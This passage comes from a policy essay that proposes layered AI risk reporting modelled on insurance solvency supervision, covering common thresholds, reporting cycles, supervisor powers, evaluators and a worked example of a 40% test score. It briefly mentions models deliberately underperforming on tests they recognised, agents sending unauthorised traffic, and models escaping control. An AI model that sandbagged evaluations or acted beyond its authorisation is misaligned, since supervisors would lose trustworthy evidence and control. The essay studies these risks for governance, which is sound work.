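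For the confidential layer, an AI developer would therefore need to file a report with its findings and reasoning, and keep the dangerous evidence on its own premises, where cleared examiners could read it. Mehta suggests something similar, with developers submitting evidence about capabilities and security but not model weights, user data or commercially sensitive internals. The law would also limit what officials could use the reports for, and would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

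Reading reports on site is slow, and a small team can't do much of it. To fund a larger team, Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withdraw its share of the funding. In the EU, the AI Office already has a legal basis for receiving full reports, so its ability to handle them depends mostly on staff and security. In the United States, Congress would first have to create a supervisor.

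### 2. A common measure

An insurer's public and private reports can be compared because both refer to the SCR. AI has no equivalent. The basic reason, according to Mehta, is that capability is not a quantity on a balance sheet, so an auditor has no accounts to reconcile. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a framework that OpenAI published in June, finds that everything in the framework depends on measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

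Does the measure have to come first? The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for supervising insurers, published guidance in July on doing it the other way round. The IAIS's *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) is mainly for emerging and developing economies. It explains how a supervisor without a modern capital formula can start by collecting ORSAs and use them to write one:

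- The risks that insurers name show what the formula should cover.
- Their own assessments show which risks could do the most damage and so need the most capital.
- Their stress tests help to set the size of each charge, but only where the test is as severe as the formula is meant to be.
- The capital they choose to hold gives a starting point for the legal requirement.

So a regime can begin before anyone has agreed on a number, which answers part of the objection. An AI supervisor could collect developers' own assessments for a few years, find out which dangers and safeguards they have in common, and then write a standard.

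The rest of the method transfers less well. Insurers may disagree about a storm, but they all state the loss in money, and many have long records of claims to support their estimates. Two AI developers' assessments may have no common unit. In the note's main practical example, a 2024 pilot in Peru, insurers had to calculate a baseline with an existing national capital model before trying their own methods. IAIS credits that model and the standard templates with making the results comparable.

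The IAIS suggests comparing insurers in groups of similar size and complexity, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If all of them have overlooked the same danger, a standard based on their reports will omit it.

Mehta offers a direct substitute for a capital figure, called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

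C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for how effectively the developer used it. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a hypothetical model with C = 10²⁷ operations, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 would score 4 × 10²⁶.

Mehta scales autonomy against the most autonomous system in the industry so far. If a rival launches a system that is a third more autonomous, A for the first model drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and its score falls by a quarter, to 3 × 10²⁶, although the model hasn't changed. Mehta regards this moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry. It is useful for ranking models, but the SCR has a fixed standard of one in 200, and a measure that falls when a competitor builds something more dangerous can't provide one. Mehta concedes that ratios and buffers could look rigorous in AI without the conditions that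 make them work in banking.

Capability thresholds are a better candidate. Developers already use them in their safety frameworks, every layer of reporting could refer to the same threshold, and the developer has promised in advance what it will do if a model reaches it. But a threshold covers only part of what the SCR covers. It describes what a model can do, not how likely harm is once safeguards are in place. A company also needs separate thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research, and no formula combines them as the standard formula combines an insurer's risks. Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately underperformed on tests they recognised.

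A workable design would probably start with common questions. The IAIS says supervisors may prescribe some of the scenarios in an ORSA while insurers add their own. An AI supervisor could ask every developer what would happen if someone stole its best model, or if its internal agents ran unmonitored for two days. The supervisor could then set a few common thresholds, each with a specified test and a rule for handling uncertainty.

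Developers would report their own figure next to the common one, as insurers compare their overall solvency needs with the SCR. Mehta recommends the same for ECAR, because a developer could otherwise lower its score by choosing convenient assumptions, as banks have done. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own models can't bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method.

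Even bank supervisors work without a complete standard. Tarullo (2026) points out that the US Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. Supervisors have therefore had wide discretion, and almost any bank failure can look like partly their fault. An AI supervisor without a common measure could still do useful work, but it would have the same difficulty defending its decisions, and outsiders would struggle to judge its performance.

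### 3. Different versions that don't mislead

A public version can mislead by leaving out unfavourable evidence or by stating a conclusion more firmly than the private one, and Anthropic's August report did both. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledging the underlying problem. He notes that the company's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

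A long report therefore isn't much protection against omissions, and every extra version gives the company another chance to choose what to leave out. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that layering makes the problem worse, because a developer that must write a short public summary has an official reason to omit things.

The law can limit this without requiring the same detail in every layer. A shorter version may contain less evidence, but it shouldn't sound more certain than the longer one. The simplest way to ensure this is for the developer to write its conclusion once, including its main doubt, and copy that wording into every layer. A separate list would describe what the public version omits and whether each omitted item strengthens or weakens the conclusion. Somebody who has read both versions would confirm the list. For the most sensitive cases, Rosenbacke and colleagues offer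 a useful rule that a government may classify a record's contents but not its existence.

Copying the same wording into every version wouldn't correct an overly optimistic conclusion. But the supervisor and the public would at least be misled in the same way, and the supervisor would have the evidence to notice the error.

The public readers would also be different. A policyholder has a contract with the insurer and can sometimes leave, and an analyst can sell the insurer's bonds. The people who might suffer from an AI catastrophe may have no dealings with the developer. Mehta notes that no market continuously reprices an AI developer's risk as its partners learn more. Public reports on AI would therefore work mainly through voters, legislators, journalists and large business customers. For them, the short part should explain what could happen to people outside the company and what the developer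 has promised to do about it, whereas an insurance customer gets a solvency ratio.

### 4. Cycles for models that change within months

Suppose a developer files its yearly report in January and starts using a new model internally in February. The supervisor would first read about that model in the next report, eleven months later. If the developer produces a new generation every four months, two more would have followed by then.

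Mehta estimates that AI capability cycles last weeks to quarters, compared with years for credit cycles, which leaves supervisors much less time to think. Bennett argues that periodic inspections and standard reports can't keep up with a complex, fast-moving industry on their own, and that regulators need continuous access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before a release could come too late, because some of the worst risks could arise while the developer is still using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but recent events support it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

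Insurers report on yearly and three-yearly cycles, but they also send figures every quarter and must produce a new ORSA without delay after a significant change in risk. An AI version would need to tie reporting more to events and less to the calendar. A developer could report within days when it first uses a much more capable model internally, when test results may have crossed a threshold, or when an important safeguard fails. It could send tables of test results every quarter and an overall assessment every six months. Only slow-changing matters, such as ownership, board structure and pay policy, would suit a yearly or three-yearly report.

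Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, already supports the half-yearly part. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes that the law require regular public risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, these would be due at least every six months, and serious security incidents would be reported to the government within 15 days.

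Faster reports are only useful if someone has time to read them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each generation took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review that it had defined beforehand. If a generation takes four months to build and six to review, then after two years the developer has built six generations and a single team has reviewed only three. They call this kind of unfinished work "review debt". They want a rule, published in advance, on which checks the developer must finish before it takes the next big step. They don't claim that a review must always be quicker than training, or that a long review is a good one.

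A reporting calendar cannot supply such a rule. If progress speeds up further, more frequent reports might just leave the supervisor with more unread reports. The premise holds only if the supervisor has enough reviewers or the developer sometimes has to wait for them.

### 5. A supervisor that can act

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He also proposed permanently embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, citing bank supervision as a precedent. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, disputed the comparison in remarks to CNBC, reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it, while the proposed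 evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill said that if the company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and is free to ignore them, they look much like an internal compliance department.

Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, confirmed that evaluators can't veto a release. But he thought they could still force a developer to make an informed decision first. This has some value because a company that has read a warning can't later say that nobody knew about the risk.

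In 2026, the US government also restricted frontier AI models without regular reports to rely on. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model after release, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Claims Journal reports that both companies thought the measures excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The government could stop a model but had no agreed body of evidence to show that it should. Embedded evaluators have the evidence but can't stop anything, while an insurance supervisor has both the evidence and the power to act on it.

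Giving one body both creates its own problems. Wills warns that supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily or become too close to the industry. Hill also saw the risk of supervisors becoming too close to banks, and added that continuous supervision is costly and may protect large companies from smaller competitors. Supervisors may also fail to use the powers they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

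The most awkward effect is that developers may report less candidly. IAIS finds that insurers share their forecasts and emerging risks openly only if they trust the supervisor not to punish them for it. A developer that expects an alarming paragraph to halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars has a reason to tone it down.

Solvency II reduces this pressure because nothing an insurer writes in its ORSA automatically raises its SCR. AI law could work the same way. Crossing a common threshold would trigger a step on a published ladder of responses, ranging from questions to an order to stop. A worrying passage in the developer's own assessment would lead to questions, but not by itself to a penalty. For incident reporting, GovAI similarly suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that protect developers who report early and candidly. It also wants someone to check that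 developers fix what went wrong.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit the power to stop to a short list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

A list like this would reassure developers that the supervisor can't interfere with everything, though companies would lobby over where each line should go. The lines would also have to leave the supervisor time to intervene, as the SCR does. Mehta points out that AI has no counterpart to a central bank that can step in once safeguards have failed. A model that has escaped control, or whose weights anyone can download, may be impossible to recall.

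### Two simpler alternatives

A legislature that doesn't accept all five premises could choose something simpler, such as a single public report with redactions, which is roughly what California requires. This needs no new institution or second set of documents. Everyone reads the same text, so the developer can't give the public a firmer conclusion than it gives officials, and readers can at least see that something is missing. But California's law doesn't make the developer show the redacted passages to anyone outside the company.

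The other is to have an independent evaluator read the private version and publish a verdict, as METR did for Anthropic. This fills the main gap in the redacted report, and evaluators may have skills that a new public agency would take years to hire. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work.

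The same announcement acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings of their own products before the 2008 crisis. To address part of this problem, Anthropic's June proposal includes a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

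The table compares the alternatives with a full copy of the insurance design.

| | Redacted public report | Evaluator reads the private version | Layers with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the withheld evidence | Nobody outside the company | An evaluator, on agreed terms | A public authority, by right |
| Can the company end the access? | It gives none | Yes, unless a law or contract prevents it | No |
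| What follows from a bad finding | Public criticism, if anyone finds out | A critical public report | Questions, then orders |
| What the public relies on | The company's honesty | The evaluator's judgement and independence | The supervisor's diligence, which is hard to see |
| How soon it could start | Already required in California | Already under way at some companies | After legislation and probably several years of building |

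The last column is weaker on publishing criticism. METR published its disagreements with Anthropic within months, while an insurance supervisor's criticism of an ORSA normally stays secret. A government that adopted the full design would benefit from keeping evaluators who can publish.

The alternatives can also be steps towards the full design. A law could require developers to send the unredacted report to a public authority, and let that authority choose the evaluator, pay it from a levy, and act on the findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that American bank supervision partly developed this way. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its own members and expelled those that failed, and statutory supervision later replaced this arrangement.

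### One estimate in four layers

An invented example shows what the layers would have to contain. A developer wants to know how well its new model can break into company networks without human help. It picks 40 tasks at random from a large collection of simulated break-ins, and the model completes 16 of them, or 40%. The developer has set a warning threshold of 50%, above which it has promised to offer the model only to vetted customers.

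Forty tasks is a small sample. The usual rough calculation gives a 95% range for the model's success rate on the whole collection:

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.15

The range therefore runs from 25% to 55%. If we loosely treat it as a bell curve around the estimate, the true rate has about a 10% chance of being above the threshold.

The model hasn't crossed the threshold on the central estimate, but it may have on the upper bound. The developer's framework should have specified beforehand which figure counts, because a company that decides afterwards will be tempted to use the convenient one. Insurance law avoids this problem by writing the 99.5% confidence level into the definition of the SCR.

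More testing would reduce the effect of chance. If the model completed 64 out of 160 tasks, the estimate would still be 40%, but the upper bound would fall to about 48%, below the threshold. More testing wouldn't help if the model had recognised the tests and held back. The estimate would then be too low, and the calculation wouldn't reveal it. The supervisor therefore needs to know how seriously the developer takes that possibility.

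The table places each item in four layers modelled on the ORSA supervisory report, the RSR and the two parts of the SFCR.

| | Own assessment (supervisor only) | Detailed report (supervisor only) | Professional part (public) | Short part (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 40%, and whether the company thinks 50% is the right threshold | 40%, broken down by type of task and compared with earlier models | 40% of 40 tasks, against a threshold of 50% | 40% against 50%, with a plain explanation of what the test measures |
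| Range | 25% to 55%, and how much higher the true figure could be if the model held back | The calculation, and the results of other methods | 25% to 55%, and what the range leaves out | The true figure could be as high as 55% |
| Evidence | What persuaded the board, and its main doubts | Results of each task and of the safeguard tests; dangerous transcripts stay on site for examiners | Method in outline, and a list of what is missing and which way it points | Whether an outside reader saw the missing evidence and agreed |
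| Planned response | What the company would do at 45%, 50% and 60%, and what each step would cost | Staff, deadlines and technical steps for restricting access | 120 more tasks by a stated date, and the result that would trigger restrictions | What will change, and when |

The short part has to explain carefully that the 40% is the share of test tasks the model completed, because many people would read it as a 40% chance of a cyberattack. The figure doesn't directly show whether anyone will misuse the model.

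A brief summary can still include the bad case. One of the invented insurers in the IAIS note has a solvency ratio of 180%, above its own target of 150%, but the ratio falls to 90% after a shock from claims. The note's one-line summary of the company's risk describes solvency under strain in climate-related scenarios and leaves out the 180% figure.

The AI developer's minimum public statement would be something like this: "Our best estimate is 40%, but the true figure could be as high as 55%. We have promised to restrict the model at 50%, so it may already be above that level. We will finish further tests by 30 June and restrict access unless they rule this out." The developer should also state whether it has withheld any evidence that weakens the conclusion, and who outside the company has read it.

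If even the figures might help an attacker or a competitor, the developer could leave out all three percentages and say that the model is probably below the warning level but may be above it. It could not shorten this to "below the warning level", because the public report would then rule out a possibility that the supervisor's report includes.
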